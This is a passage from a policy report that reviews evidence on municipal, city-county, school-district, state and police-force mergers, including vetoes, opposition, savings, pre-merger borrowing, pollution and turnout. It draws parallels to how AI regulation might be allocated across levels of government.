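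The researchers counted a substantial change whenever the number of municipalities had fallen by more than 5% since their data began or since the last such change. They found 61. They then tested whether these changes tended to follow three problems that politicians often give as reasons for mergers:

- a recession in either of the two previous years
- a recent rise in the share of people living in cities
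- a recent increase in the tasks that local governments perform, as rated by experts.

To estimate how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of a merger, they fitted four logistic regression models to 1,084 observations, each covering one country in one year. The models allow for some countries being more prone to mergers than others. Two assume that the factors have the same effects in all countries, and two let the effects differ according to who decides. One model of each kind also accounts for average municipality size and national election years.

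With all the countries together, none of the three problems had a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level. Separating the countries by who decides gave a different picture:

| Recent problem | Central government decides | Local or regional bodies decide |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Growth of cities | No clear effect | Mergers more likely |
| More local tasks | Mergers more likely | Mergers less likely |

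In the model with all the controls, the coefficients imply that new tasks roughly tripled the odds of a substantial change where the central government decides, and cut the odds by about 40% elsewhere. Askim and colleagues think that central politicians worry about whether small municipalities can deliver services, while local politicians feel the loss of residents and taxes more directly. New tasks may also bring a municipality money and staff, which help it resist a merger.

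The results changed little when the researchers looked back three years instead of two, or when they left out, one at a time, the four countries with the most changes. The results were less stable when the researchers counted a fall of only 3% or 4% as substantial, because one of the differences between the two groups of countries was no longer significant. The article's text and the note to its chart are inconsistent about which one.

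The study cannot show that the problems caused the mergers. A decline in farming, for example, could both drive people into cities and push villages to merge. The study also did not measure what politicians were paying attention to. It had no data on failed proposals, such as those in Finland in 2011, Wales in 2015 and Cyprus in 2016, so a problem that often prompts failed attempts would appear to have no effect. It looked only for new tasks that came before a merger, whereas Denmark handed out tasks as part of its 2007 reform.

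Central and local decisions are also hard to separate. Ukraine counts as a country where the centre decides, but a 2015 national law there led to many voluntary mergers.

Local vetoes did not prevent change. In the study's list, 39 of the 61 changes happened in countries where local or regional bodies decide, 20 of them in Iceland and the Netherlands. The count exaggerates this, because Denmark's removal of nearly two-thirds of its municipalities in one year counts as one change, while Iceland's gradual mergers count as eleven. But the number of Swiss municipalities also fell by 25% after 2000, even though local citizens vote on mergers, according to the research project *Why Municipalities Merge and What It's Worth*.

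Askim and colleagues infer that moving the decision to another level of government changes which problems lead to reform. Nobody has tested this for AI, but if it carries over, Congress would be more likely to act when state agencies visibly cannot do their job, and states would be more likely to act when their own residents suffer.

### What people stand to lose

Voters rarely ask for a merger, and its savings may take years to appear, while the politicians who support it suffer politically straight away. Resistance usually comes from people who would lose office, tax revenue, enforcement powers, identity or a favourable rule. Most of these losses have a counterpart in AI regulation.

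When two councils merge, they usually have to give up seats. Hyytinen, Saarimaa and Tukiainen (2014), in *Electoral vulnerability and size of local governments*, found that Finnish councillors were more likely to vote for a merger the less it endangered their own seats. An earlier version, *Seat competitiveness and redistricting* (2013), attributes this to the councillors' own motives rather than pressure from voters. State legislators are the nearest equivalent in AI. A federal law would take away an issue they can build a reputation on, but they would keep their seats, so they have less reason to fight it than a councillor has to fight a merger that would eliminate their job.

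Tax revenue matters most to places that have more of it than their neighbours. *The political economy of territorial integration referendums* (Strebel, 2023) examined about 1,500 Swiss votes and found that municipalities were less willing to merge with poorer partners. This reluctance was weaker where the richer municipality would make up a larger share of the merged population, presumably because it would keep more control over the money. A town that hosts a data centre has a similar reason to refuse a merger that would share out the property tax. It may also oppose a national permitting law that takes away its power to bargain with the company. California and Ireland gain jobs and taxes from technology companies, so they would probably want a large say in any joint regulator.

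State attorneys general could lose enforcement powers under a broad federal law, which could stop cases like the eight states' suits against OpenAI. Most of them are elected, so a well-known case can also help them at the next election. National regulators in Europe would similarly lose power if cases moved to the Commission or to a lead regulator in another country. Italy's data protection authority, for example, would have less to do if another authority handled every complaint about chatbots. Scharpf's account suggests that governments will defend such powers even when a joint arrangement would serve their citizens better.

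*Why voluntary municipal merger projects fail* (Strebel, 2019) examined votes in 541 Swiss municipalities on 166 proposed mergers and found that practical pressures and the wish for self-government both affected the results. Identity is a weaker force with AI, but people may still want their own country or state to decide what a chatbot can say to a child, and a politician can appeal to that wish whether or not a larger regulator would do the job better.

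Developers mainly stand to lose a favourable rule, such as a lenient state law or supervision by a regulator they already know. Those who benefit from a strict state law have just as much to lose, which helps explain why unions and consumer advocates opposed the June 2026 draft. None of these groups has a formal vote, so they must persuade someone who does. Their positions can change, as OpenAI's did on California's frontier AI law.

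### Who has a formal veto

The table below lists the vetoes involved in adopting a reform. Courts may strike the reform down later, but Tsebelis leaves them out of his basic count because their powers vary so much between countries. The last column matters because, as Scharpf argues, players who are content with what happens after a refusal have little reason to compromise.

| Reform | Who must agree | Votes needed | If they refuse |
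|---|---|---|---|
| US federal statute | House, Senate and president | A majority in each chamber, but usually 60 senators to end debate; two-thirds of both chambers to override the president | Existing federal and state laws continue |
| Interstate compact | The legislature and usually the governor of each joining state; also Congress if the compact could weaken federal power | Normally a majority in each legislature and in Congress | A state that refuses keeps its own law, and the others can go ahead if enough of them join |
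| EU regulation, under the ordinary procedure | The Commission, which makes the proposal; the European Parliament; the Council | A majority in Parliament; in the Council, usually 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population | Existing EU law continues, along with national laws where the EU has none |
| Municipal merger, imposed centrally | The national government or parliament | Usually a parliamentary majority | The municipalities stay as they are |
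| Municipal merger, decided locally | Each council or its voters, and in some countries a regional government | Usually a majority in each municipality | A municipality that refuses stays separate, and the others may merge without it |

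## Merging or redrawing territories: which attempts were adopted

When an American city merges with the county around it, one government takes over the work of both. Residents usually decide on a merger by referendum, and over the long history of these votes they have rejected about four in five proposals.

Published counts of city-county consolidation attempts differ in their totals and in the periods they cover. One that often appears has 27 approvals in 105 referendums between 1902 and 2010. Kelly, in an article for the DeVoe Moore Center in Florida, gives 39 successes in 166 attempts since 1815. The National League of Cities, which represents city governments, reports that voters rejected three-quarters of nearly 100 proposals over forty years. The most detailed source is the National Association of Counties' *City-County Consolidation Proposals*, which lists 170 proposals from 1805 to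 2010 and marks 40 as passed.

Kelly's numbers probably come from a slightly different version of that list, since both give a success rate of 23.5%. But eight of the 40 successes date from before 1921 and have no recorded vote. Glendening and Atkins, in *City-County Consolidation*, a study from about 1979, found that state legislatures had imposed seven of the eight. Without those eight, 32 of 162 proposals passed, or about 20%. Glendening and Atkins' count of referendums gives the same rate.

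| Count | Period | Attempts | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonly repeated figure | 1902–2010 | 105 | 27 | 25.7% |
| Kelly | Since 1815 | 166 | 39 | 23.5% |
| National Association of Counties, whole list | 1805–2010 | 170 | 40 | 23.5% |
| The same list without the eight early mergers | 1921–2010 | 162 | 32 | 19.8% |
| Glendening and Atkins, referendums only | 1921–1979 | 85 | 17 | 20.0% |

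The figure of 105 is too low to be a full count. Glendening and Atkins had already found 85 referendums by 1979, and the counties' list has 72 more proposals after that year. The person who compiled the lower figure must have used a narrower definition or missed some votes. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because the success rate is between a fifth and a quarter in every count.

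All of these figures make merging or redrawing territories look more successful than it is, because most proposals fail before anyone votes on them. Glendening and Atkins blame this on hostile interests and a lack of active support.

The success rate looks better from 2000 to 2010, when eight of 21 proposals passed. Five of those eight were in rural counties in Georgia and Kansas where fewer than 900 people voted. Louisville, Kentucky, was the only large city among the eight.

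### Two majorities instead of one

Some states require a merger to win a majority both inside the city and in the rest of the county. Suppose 60,000 people vote in the city and 60% of them favour a merger, while 40,000 vote in the rest of the county and 40% of them favour it. The merger wins 52,000 of the 100,000 votes but fails because it lacks a majority outside the city. Glendening and Atkins cite a 1978 survey that found such a rule in nine states.

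Tennessee has this rule. The blog Smart City Memphis counts at least 18 merger votes in the state, three of them successful. In 2010 a proposal to merge Memphis with Shelby County passed narrowly in the city but lost heavily outside it (Boudreau, 2010, *Measure To Merge Memphis And Shelby County Fails In County*).

The requirement for a second majority explains few of the failures. Nine proposals on the counties' list failed even though more than half of all voters supported them, probably because they did not reach the second majority. One of them, in Roanoke, Virginia, had 66% support in 1969. If all nine had passed, the success rate since 1921 would have risen only from 20% to 25%, because most proposals did not win a majority of all voters.

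In *Beyond the City–County Divide*, Acuff (2022) finds that city voters generally favour mergers and voters outside the city generally oppose them. He looked at votes since 2000 by precinct, the smallest area for which officials report results. Support was higher where people had more education and more valuable homes, and in areas with more Hispanic residents. It was lower where household incomes were higher. Since home values and incomes had opposite relationships with support, a suburb's wealth does not by itself explain how it votes.

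### What the successful campaigns shared

In 1974 the political scientists Walter Rosenbaum and Gladys Kammerer compared a successful merger to a revolution. A local government first fails to deal with a serious problem. Residents then lose faith in the government's structure as well as its officials. Finally a scandal or emergency forces a decision. Johnson and Feiock (1999), in *Revolutionary Change in Local Governance*, applied this account to nine merger votes and found it fitted, but also stressed professional campaigns and local leaders who promote the merger.

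Jacksonville and Tampa, two Florida cities that were growing and changing quickly, both voted on mergers in 1967. In Tampa, which could annex land on its edges and raise money for schools and roads, only 26% of voters supported a merger. Jacksonville could not annex its suburbs, and its schools had lost their accreditation; 65% of voters there approved the merger. Nashville rejected a merger in 1958, when there was no triggering event and opponents ran the stronger campaign, but accepted one in 1962.

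A crisis is easy to find in a city's history once you know that the merger passed. Norfolk was annexing land near Virginia Beach, so Virginia Beach fits the account only if an outside threat counts as a crisis.

A comparison from Indiana avoids some of this difficulty. *Remaking Local Government* (Taylor, Faulk and Schaal, 2017) studied four proposed mergers that went to a vote between 2008 and 2012 under the same state law. Two small towns, Zionsville and Yorktown, proposed to merge with the townships around them and won 79% and 73% of the vote. Townships in Indiana do little beyond fire protection, poor relief and looking after parks and cemeteries. The cities of Muncie and Evansville proposed to merge with their counties and got 38% and 33%.

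The main difference was who would pay. City residents in Muncie and Evansville helped fund the county sheriff's patrols outside the city through their county taxes. Both merger plans would have moved that cost to the residents of the patrolled areas. This shift was in line with Olson's principle of fiscal equivalence, but it gave rural taxpayers a strong reason to vote no. The town mergers were expected to change hardly anyone's taxes. The towns also resembled their surroundings more closely than the cities did. In Muncie, 30% of residents were poor, compared with 6.5% in the rest of the county. With only four cases, Taylor and colleagues cannot tell how much each difference mattered.

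The Evansville merger got the lowest vote of the four, despite two apparent advantages. The city and its county already ran twelve joint departments, which might have made a full merger seem a small step. The mayor, the local newspaper and eventually the sheriff also supported it.

Sponsors of mergers often promise savings, but voters seem to respond poorly to that promise. Taylor and colleagues cite case studies by Suzanne Leland and Kurt Thurmaier in which mergers promoted as economic development tended to pass, while those promoted as a way to cut duplication or share money between suburbs and city tended to fail. According to Hutcheson's *Ready to Join* (2019), Louisville's business leaders paid for a campaign that promoted a merger as economic development.

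Race also played a part. Kelly quotes a 2006 paper in which Jered Carr, Richard Feiock and Linda Johnson say that supporters of mergers in the 1960s probably won votes by suggesting that adding white suburbs would limit the growing political power of Black residents. A merger can therefore pass for reasons unrelated to how well it would run services.

Some mergers passed after voters had rejected them more than once. Louisville's lost by 1,458 votes in 1982 and lost again in 1983 before it passed in 2000. Athens, Georgia, approved its merger on the fourth referendum and Augusta on the fifth. But in Tallahassee, Florida, support fell from 47% in 1971 to 40% in 1992. County commissioners there put the idea to voters again on the November 2026 ballot, this time as a non-binding question. Even if voters approved it, a merger would need further legislation and another referendum, according to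 the Tallahassee Chamber's *Leon County* (2026).

State legislatures can avoid this obstacle by imposing a merger, which is how some of the largest American cities, including New York and Philadelphia, got their present borders. The practice almost died out in the twentieth century. Indiana's legislature merged Indianapolis with its county in 1969. Nevada's legislature tried to do the same with Las Vegas in 1975, but the state's supreme court struck the merger down.

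### How the United States lost 100,000 school districts

Americans accepted far more mergers when the territories were school districts. The country had about 117,000 districts around 1940 and about 18,000 by 1970, and it has about 13,000 now. Many of the early districts ran a single school with one teacher.

The spread of high schools made those districts obsolete. About 9% of American 18-year-olds graduated from high school in 1910, and about half did in 1940. One teacher in a single room could teach reading and arithmetic to children of all ages, but could hardly teach teenagers chemistry, algebra and a foreign language as well. A high school needed several teachers and enough pupils to justify them, and buses and better roads let it draw those pupils from a wider area. The economist William Fischel argues in *Making the Grade* (2009) that rural voters mostly accepted mergers because families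 wanted schools that prepared children for high school, and a district without them was a less attractive place to buy a home.

State aid lowered the cost of merging school districts. From 1925, for example, New York paid part of the building and transport costs of rural districts that merged, and Japan later offered similar financial incentives for municipal mergers. US states' share of ordinary school spending also rose from about 17% in 1920 to 40% in 1950. This probably weakened a common objection to merging, because a district that depends less on local property tax has less to lose by joining a poorer neighbour.

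State law then pushed many of the holdouts to merge. A 1959 Indiana law required every county to plan larger districts. Taylor and colleagues give census figures for comparing these districts with the state's other local governments, which faced no such pressure.

| Indiana | 1952 | 1962 | 1972 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School districts | 1,115 | 884 | 315 | 291 |
| Municipalities | 540 | 546 | 546 | 569 |
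| Townships | 1,009 | 1,009 | 1,008 | 1,006 |

The number of school districts fell by almost two-thirds in the ten years after 1962, while municipalities and townships stayed as they were. The same people lived in all of them, so a general attachment to small government cannot explain the difference. The table does not show how much of the fall came from the law and how much from money or parents' wishes, because all three operated at the same time. A legislature with the power to impose mergers will not necessarily keep using it. In 2007 a state commission recommended abolishing the townships and merging more of the small school districts, but Indiana's legislators enacted almost none of its proposals.

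Residents gave up their district because they got a high school in return, which the district could not have provided at a reasonable price. A state that cannot recruit anyone able to test a frontier model is in a similar position to a district with one teacher. But rural children had to attend school in person, whereas a state can use another government's test results without giving up any territory.

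### Denmark's 2007 reform

Denmark had cut its municipalities from more than 1,100 to 275 in 1970. Five of these, on the island of Bornholm, agreed to merge after a referendum in 2001, which left 271. The national government then decided that most of the others should merge as well but let them choose their partners. The political scientist Kjaer, in *Redrawing the map*, describes how it was done:

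1. **January 2004.** A commission published its recommendations on the structure of the public sector. The interior minister soon made it clear that small municipalities would have to merge.
2. **June 2004.** The government and its allies in parliament agreed on a minimum of 20,000 inhabitants and recommended 30,000. They also asked municipalities to join places where their residents already worked and shopped.
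3. **By the end of December 2004.** Each municipality negotiated with its neighbours and told the ministry which of them it wanted to join.
4. **March to June 2005.** The ministry produced a draft map, and further talks settled most of the remaining disputes. Parliament passed the final map on 29 June.
5. **November 2005.** Voters elected councils for the new municipalities. These councils spent 2006 preparing while the old ones kept services running.
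6. **1 January 2007.** The new municipalities took over.

The reform merged 239 municipalities into 66 and left 32 unchanged, for a total of 98. The average population of a municipality rose from about 20,000 to about 55,000. The reform also replaced the 14 provinces with five. Municipalities already ran schools, daycare and care for the elderly, and the reform gave them new work such as specialised social care and services for the unemployed. These added responsibilities must have made the change easier for some local politicians to accept.

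A municipality could choose which neighbour to merge with, if that neighbour agreed. It could stay small only if it signed a binding agreement for a larger neighbour to handle some of its tasks. Parliament created this exemption for islands, but two mainland municipalities used it as well as five island ones.

Some villages did not want to join the same neighbouring municipality as the rest of their own. The government sent Thorkild Simonsen, a respected former interior minister from a rival party, to mediate in the difficult cases. Twelve local referendums were held on his recommendation, and in 19 municipalities the border was moved slightly so that some residents could join a different neighbour.

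Three municipalities were left without a partner. One had the lowest local tax rate in Denmark and did not want to share it, so the government added it to a merger that its neighbours had already agreed. Another had huge debts because its mayor had overspent and made risky investments, and the municipality next door refused to take them on. The government forced the two to merge, but gave them a subsidy and let them keep separate tax rates for a time.

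A small Danish municipality that refused to merge with any neighbour could expect parliament to choose one for it, whereas a no vote in an American referendum keeps the existing city and county. Even a reluctant Danish council therefore did better by negotiating. The deadline also helped, because the government wanted voters to elect the new councils in the local elections due in November 2005.

Kjaer judges that most Danes found the new map reasonable, although he relies partly on his own observation and notes that nobody has written a definitive history of the reform. A population threshold is easy to apply, but it applies only to small places. Copenhagen and many of its suburbs did not merge, because the suburbs often had just over 20,000 people. If the aim had been to match borders to the area where people live and work, the capital would have been an obvious place to start.

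### Redrawing states in Germany and India

States have constitutions, parliaments and sometimes a vote in national lawmaking, so they are harder to merge than municipalities. Germany has held referendums on two such mergers since the Second World War, and one passed.

In 1945 the American and French armies divided the old states of Baden and Württemberg between their occupation zones, which led to three new states in south-west Germany. Their governments could not agree on how to reunite them, so in 1951 the federal parliament passed a law that called a vote on merging them into one. The law divided the area into four voting districts and required a majority overall and in at least three of the four.

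In the December 1951 vote, more than 90% supported the merger in each of the two Württemberg districts, as did 57% in North Baden, while 62% in South Baden voted against it. The merger won the three districts it needed and about 70% of the total vote, and Baden-Württemberg came into being in April 1952.

If the law had instead required a majority in each of the two old states, the merger would have failed, because about 52% of voters in Baden as a whole opposed it. A trial poll in 1950 had already shown roughly how each district would vote, so politicians who argued about the counting rule were arguing about the outcome. Opponents in Baden took the matter to Germany's constitutional court, which let the vote go ahead but ruled in 1956 that the people of Baden were entitled to another vote. They got it in 1970, when 82% chose to stay in the merged state.

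Berlin and Brandenburg, the state that surrounds it, tried to merge in 1996. Both governments had signed a treaty, and both parliaments had approved it by the necessary two-thirds. It also needed a majority of voters in each state. About 53% of voters in Berlin said yes, but about 63% in Brandenburg said no. Many Brandenburgers worried about Berlin's debts and about being outnumbered by the capital. The Danish municipality next to the indebted one had similar objections, but unlike that municipality, Brandenburg's voters could block the merger.

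The counting rule did not cause this failure. Brandenburg's majority against was so large that the merger would also have lost if officials had added the two states' votes together. A different rule can help a merger pass when most people want it, but this one could have passed only if the rule ignored most of the people who voted.

India's constitution requires much less. Parliament can create a state, merge two or move a border by an ordinary majority. The president must first send the bill to the legislature of any affected state for its opinion, but Parliament does not have to follow that opinion. In 1956 Parliament redrew much of the country, largely by language, into 14 states and six territories under central control. In January 2014 the legislature of Andhra Pradesh rejected a bill to split the state. Parliament passed the bill the following month, and Telangana became a state in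 June.

Even so, creating Telangana took decades. People there had campaigned for a separate state since the 1960s. The national government announced in 2009 that it would create one, then hesitated for years after protests and resignations in the rest of Andhra Pradesh. Opponents had only a weak formal veto, but they could still make the change politically difficult.

India has mostly used its power to redraw states to make them smaller. It carved Telangana out of a larger state, as it had done with three other new states in 2000. People who demand a new border usually want a government closer to their own language or region. Making states easier to redraw may therefore widen the gap between a government's territory and the reach of an AI system, if local identity drives the demand. Redrawing states is much harder in the United States, where the constitution forbids merging states, or forming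 a new one from parts of existing ones, without the consent of Congress and the state legislatures concerned.

### The plan to merge police forces in England and Wales

England and Wales have 43 local police forces, most of which have kept their boundaries for over half a century. In January 2026 the British government proposed replacing this system with three levels: local policing areas, a smaller number of regional forces, and a National Police Service. The plan is a close parallel to reorganising for AI services that cross borders, because the government defends it partly by pointing to crime that crosses borders online.

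The plan is far from adopted. Bernard Hogan-Howe, a former head of London's Metropolitan Police, reviewed the number of forces for the government and has submitted his findings. The government had not published them by mid-November, but Shaw (2026), in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform*, reports that Hogan-Howe is believed to recommend fewer than a dozen forces. Mergers would require legislation, and Shaw saw no prospect of it yet. On 18 November the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced about 200 local commands, roughly matching council areas. The Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026) gives no number for the regional forces. Mansfield (2026), in *Future of Wales's four police forces unclear under Home Office overhaul*, reports that the future of the four Welsh forces is also unclear.

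Online crime is mainly an argument for the national service. Officials say that about 90% of crime now has a digital element, according to The Record's *UK plans sweeping overhaul of policing amid surge in online crimes*. That figure is weak evidence of how much crime crosses borders, since even a threat texted to a neighbour has a digital element. Fraud and hacking are better examples, because the criminal may be far from the victim. Comms Council UK's *Home Office White Paper proposes new National Police Service* (2026) describes a plan under which the national service would lead on both, with the number of local forces left to the separate review.

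The case for merging the forces themselves is mainly about size. Mahmood told members of Parliament in September that it is very difficult for 43 forces of different sizes to handle both neighbourhood crime and specialist investigations well, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The regional level would handle work such as forensics, firearms and public order. Supporters also expect savings from having fewer headquarters. Most of these arguments would apply without the internet, so the plan relies on online crime to justify moving work to a national body, but only loosely to justify redrawing borders.

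Opposition to the police mergers resembles opposition to municipal mergers. Shaw counts 29 elected police and crime commissioners and two deputy mayors who have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to stop the mergers. They say that forces already work together on specialist tasks and that there is no evidence larger forces perform better. The commissioners also have a personal stake, like the Finnish councillors who feared for their seats, because the government plans to abolish their jobs. The Thames Valley PCC's *75% oppose Government plans to merge Thames Valley Police* (2026) reports the commissioner's survey, but the 75% are a share of those who responded, who may not be typical of residents.

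Money is also a problem. The head of Greater Manchester Police puts the initial cost at "a couple of billion quid", and forces with different levels of funding would have to share a budget. The chiefs of a few poorer forces, including Cleveland and Gloucestershire, support mergers as a way to survive financially. The heads of the Metropolitan Police and the National Crime Agency also support them.

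Parliament could impose the mergers over local objections, as the Scottish Parliament did when it replaced Scotland's eight forces with one in 2013. It is harder to get a government to give the mergers time and risk its popularity on them. An earlier plan for England and Wales collapsed in 2006. Burnham is reportedly lukewarm about the current plan, partly because he wants to give more power to local mayors, and the Conservatives and Reform UK oppose it. Shaw thinks an election in 2028 could end the plan if it has not passed by then.

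### Has anyone redrawn territory because of AI?

No government appears to have merged jurisdictions or redrawn a border to regulate AI. The closest cases concern land for data centres. In 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex a site outside the city where a developer wanted to build a data centre with access to city water. Annexation would have moved the city's border to accommodate the building and its water supply, but it would not have given the city any more power over the AI services that might run there.

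Nobody has tried merging territories to govern AI services, probably because a merger takes years, while companies release new models every few months. A merger would also do little to close the gap between a jurisdiction's borders and a service's reach. If Iowa and Nebraska merged, with the consent of both legislatures and of Congress, the new state would have about 1.5% of the US population. Its attorney general would still have to sue OpenAI much as the attorneys general of Iowa and Nebraska are doing now.

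## What mergers achieved and why some were undone

Governments usually promise that a merger will save money. Comparing spending in merged and unmerged municipalities is a misleading way to test this when municipalities choose for themselves whether to merge. Suppose that villages losing population are the most likely to look for a partner. Their spending per resident was already rising, because fewer people were paying for the same town hall and roads, and it will probably keep rising after the merger. A researcher who compared them with growing towns would blame the merger for an increase caused by people moving away. If well-run municipalities find partners more easily, the same comparison can instead overstate the savings from merging.

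Denmark's 2007 reform avoided much of this problem, because the government's population threshold largely settled which municipalities had to merge. Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and colleagues (2016), in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Policy Expenditure*, used this to make a difference-in-differences comparison between merged and unchanged municipalities, which looks at how much each group changed rather than at how much it spends. Some invented figures show why this matters:

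| Spending per resident, in kroner | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged municipalities | 50,000 | 56,000 | +6,000 |
| Unchanged municipalities | 47,000 | 54,000 | +7,000 |

In this example, the merged municipalities spent 3,000 kroner more per resident than the others before the reform and 2,000 more after it. Their spending per resident therefore rose by 1,000 kroner less than the others' did, which is the estimated saving. Comparing only spending after the reform would make the mergers look like a failure.

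The method assumes that without the mergers, spending would have grown by the same amount in both groups, which nobody can check directly. The Danish municipalities that had to merge were smaller than the rest, and many of those that did not merge were around Copenhagen, so spending might have grown differently in the two groups anyway. The comparison is still much fairer than one between municipalities that chose to merge and those that refused.

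### Savings in some areas and losses in others

Blom-Hansen and colleagues found that the Danish mergers had no overall effect on spending. Higher costs in some areas cancelled out savings in others, and for most services the size of the municipality made no difference. They also point out that merging is itself expensive. Taxpayers do not recover that expense if the merger saves nothing afterwards.

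Mergers are most likely to save money on administration, since a merged municipality needs only one chief executive and one payroll office. Tavares (2018), in *Municipal Amalgamations and Their Effects*, reviewed 52 studies from around the world and found savings mostly in general administration, such as office staff and supplies. Administration is a small part of what a municipality does. If it takes a tenth of the budget and a merger cuts it by 10%, total spending falls by 1%, which a slight increase in the cost of schools or social care would cancel out.

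Tavares gives three reasons why the other services rarely get cheaper. Most of these services depend on labour, which has to grow with the population. Larger organisations also need more managers to coordinate them. And many costs depend on things a merger does not change, such as the weather, the terrain and the age of the residents.

A 2009 review for a commission on local government in New Jersey judged municipalities of 25,000 to 250,000 people the most efficient. Smaller ones did badly at specialised work and at services that need expensive equipment or buildings. But the review classed more than 80% of municipal services as routine and labour-intensive, and size helps little with those. Policing includes both kinds of work. Small communities ran routine patrols efficiently, while larger ones were better at special investigations. This somewhat supports the British government's plan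 to keep neighbourhood policing local and move specialist work to larger units, although the review does not specify a size for those units.

Spending is an incomplete measure of success, because a municipality may spend less by becoming more efficient or by letting its services decline. Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew (2021) complain in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Effectiveness* that most research looks at spending because good indicators of how well services work are scarce. House prices offer an indirect check, since people will pay more to live where services are good. In the Netherlands, mergers reduced administrative spending but did not raise house prices, so buyers do not seem to have noticed any improvement in services.

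A more recent review, *Do Municipal Amalgamations Work?* (Zheng, Sun and De Witte, 2026), similarly concludes that mergers often fail to produce economies of scale and have limited effects on public services. It also separates the effects on a merged municipality as a whole from the effects on the places inside it, which most researchers have neglected. A merger that leaves average spending unchanged can still shift money and influence from one former municipality to another, sometimes before the merger takes effect.

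### Borrowing before the merger

A municipality that expects to merge can borrow money and leave the merged municipality to repay it. Suppose a village of 2,000 people is about to merge with a town of 18,000 and borrows 10 million kronor for a sports hall. Without the merger, each villager would owe 5,000 kronor. After the merger, 20,000 people share the debt and each owes 500, so the villagers together pay 1 million. If the hall is worth 3 million to them and nothing to the town, the villagers gain 2 million while the village and town together lose 7 million. The town has much less incentive to do the same, because its own residents would repay 90% of whatever it borrowed.

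Economists call this free-riding, and the best-known evidence of it comes from Sweden. Jordahl and Liang (2010), in *Merged Municipalities, Higher debt*, studied a reform that took effect in 1952 but was expected for several years beforehand. Municipalities that were going to merge increased their debt between 1948 and 1952. The extra borrowing amounted to 52% of the new debt they issued, or 1.5% of their revenue, so all their new debt came to only about 3% of revenue. A merged municipality could probably cope with that, though it would need a good many administrative savings to repay it.

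Tyrefors Hinnerich (2009), in *Do merging local governments free ride on their counterparts*, examined a Swedish reform that made mergers compulsory. He also found free-riding, which he describes as economically large.

One part of the theory, the "law of 1/n", predicts that municipalities borrow more when they merge in larger groups, because each repays a smaller share of its own borrowing. If the municipalities are equal in size, each repays half of what it borrows in a merger of two, but only a tenth in a merger of ten. Jordahl and Liang found no sign of this effect. Perhaps councillors realised that others would share the bill without working out how large their own share would be.

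Free-riding also makes mergers harder to evaluate. If municipalities spend heavily in their last year of independence, spending will fall afterwards whether or not the merger improved efficiency. A researcher who uses that year as the baseline will report a false saving, so the comparison should start from a year before anyone expected the merger.

Governments can limit the problem by controlling municipal finances between the announcement and the merger. Denmark had special rules for this before 2007, but Norway had none when it merged municipalities in the following decade.

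### When pollution crosses the old border

Schools and daycare mostly serve people who live inside the municipality, so the old borders left little mismatch for a merger to correct. Pollution is a better parallel to AI, because one government can permit a factory whose smoke drifts over another government's residents. The evidence for mergers is more favourable on pollution. Zheng and colleagues report that newer research on transitional economies finds that mergers improved environmental governance, with mixed economic results.

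In China, higher authorities often merge a county into a neighbouring city, making the county an urban district under the city's control. Lv, Zheng and Ge (2024), in *Does administrative division adjustment reduce air pollution?*, used a difference-in-differences comparison and found that these mergers significantly reduced air pollution, including near borders. *Vertical Regulatory Reform and Air Pollution*, which uses data from 2008 to 2021, also finds a reduction, mainly in border areas and in western China.

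Olson's principle would predict a larger effect near borders. A county has little reason to restrain a factory when the people downwind live in the next county, but after a merger the same government is responsible for both. But better coordination is probably not the whole explanation. Lv and colleagues attribute the cleaner air to changes in the mix of industries, a greater role for markets and limits on the size of government. Chinese officials also choose which counties to merge, so the selection problem that Denmark largely avoided may affect these results.

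Counties that were absorbed as city districts generally did worse economically afterwards, according to *The Price of Losing Autonomy*. The decline appeared first in residents' bank deposits and later in broader measures of the local economy. A comparison of cases within Hangzhou links it to the loss of administrative autonomy. If business slowed in these places, that may account for some of the cleaner air.

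Chaohu Lake, in the eastern Chinese province of Anhui, is an unusually direct test of mergers because officials redrew city boundaries partly to clean up the water. The cities of Hefei and Chaohu had each managed part of the lake and planned only for that part. They argued over who was responsible, and the measures they agreed on were usually compromises. In 2011 the national government approved a plan to abolish the prefecture-level city of Chaohu and divide most of its territory among three neighbours, which put the whole lake inside Hefei.

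Li, Liu and Cai (2022), in *Water pollution and administrative division adjustments*, estimated what would have happened otherwise with a synthetic control, a weighted average of unaffected places chosen to match the lake's earlier record. Levels of ammonia nitrogen, a common pollutant from sewage and farming, improved, but two other important measures, chemical oxygen demand and dissolved oxygen, got worse. In 2015 an algal bloom covered 42% of the lake, the largest share in nearly eight years.

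Even the improvement may not be due to the merger. Planned government investment in cleaning up the lake rose from about 7 billion yuan in 2006–2010 to nearly 11 billion in 2011–2015, and a synthetic control cannot separate the effect of that money from the merger's.

Li and colleagues blame the disappointing results on Hefei's priorities. The city had gained land as well as a lake, and it used the land for industry and housing. When development conflicted with pollution control, the city often chose development. The reform ended the quarrel between the two cities, but it gave sole charge of the lake to a government with strong reasons to tolerate pollution. Similarly, a regulator with authority over everyone a chatbot affects may still be lenient with the company if the regulator's own government is competing for data centres and jobs.

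### Turnout and the voice of small places

The village with the sports hall had its own council before the merger. In a merged council of 25 seats, its share by population would be two or three seats. Its residents can now also vote on what happens in the town, but they can no longer decide anything by themselves. Zheng and colleagues report that smaller areas lose political representation in mergers.

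People may respond to mergers by not voting. Researchers have found lower turnout after mergers or increases in size in Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Portugal and Israel, but no effect in South Africa and Finland, and small increases in Canada and Italy. Studies of the Netherlands and Japan have produced conflicting results. In *Process matters*, Bolgherini and Paparo (2023) suspected that the way governments carry out mergers might explain the differences, and compared merged municipalities in ten European countries.

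Turnout was particularly low where the national government had imposed the merger, and it was also low after mergers that were not part of a wider national reform. It was higher where many municipalities had merged and where the partners were similar in size, perhaps because no single partner could dominate the new council. The population of the merged municipality had no significant effect, so people do not seem to stay at home mainly because a larger government is more distant from them.

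Bolgherini and Paparo compared only places that had merged, and looked at one election after each merger. Their results therefore show which mergers had lower turnout, but not whether merging reduces turnout or whether any effect lasts. Strebel and Schakel (2024), in *When do subnational jurisdictional mergers impact voting?*, describe the fall in turnout found by earlier research as partly temporary.

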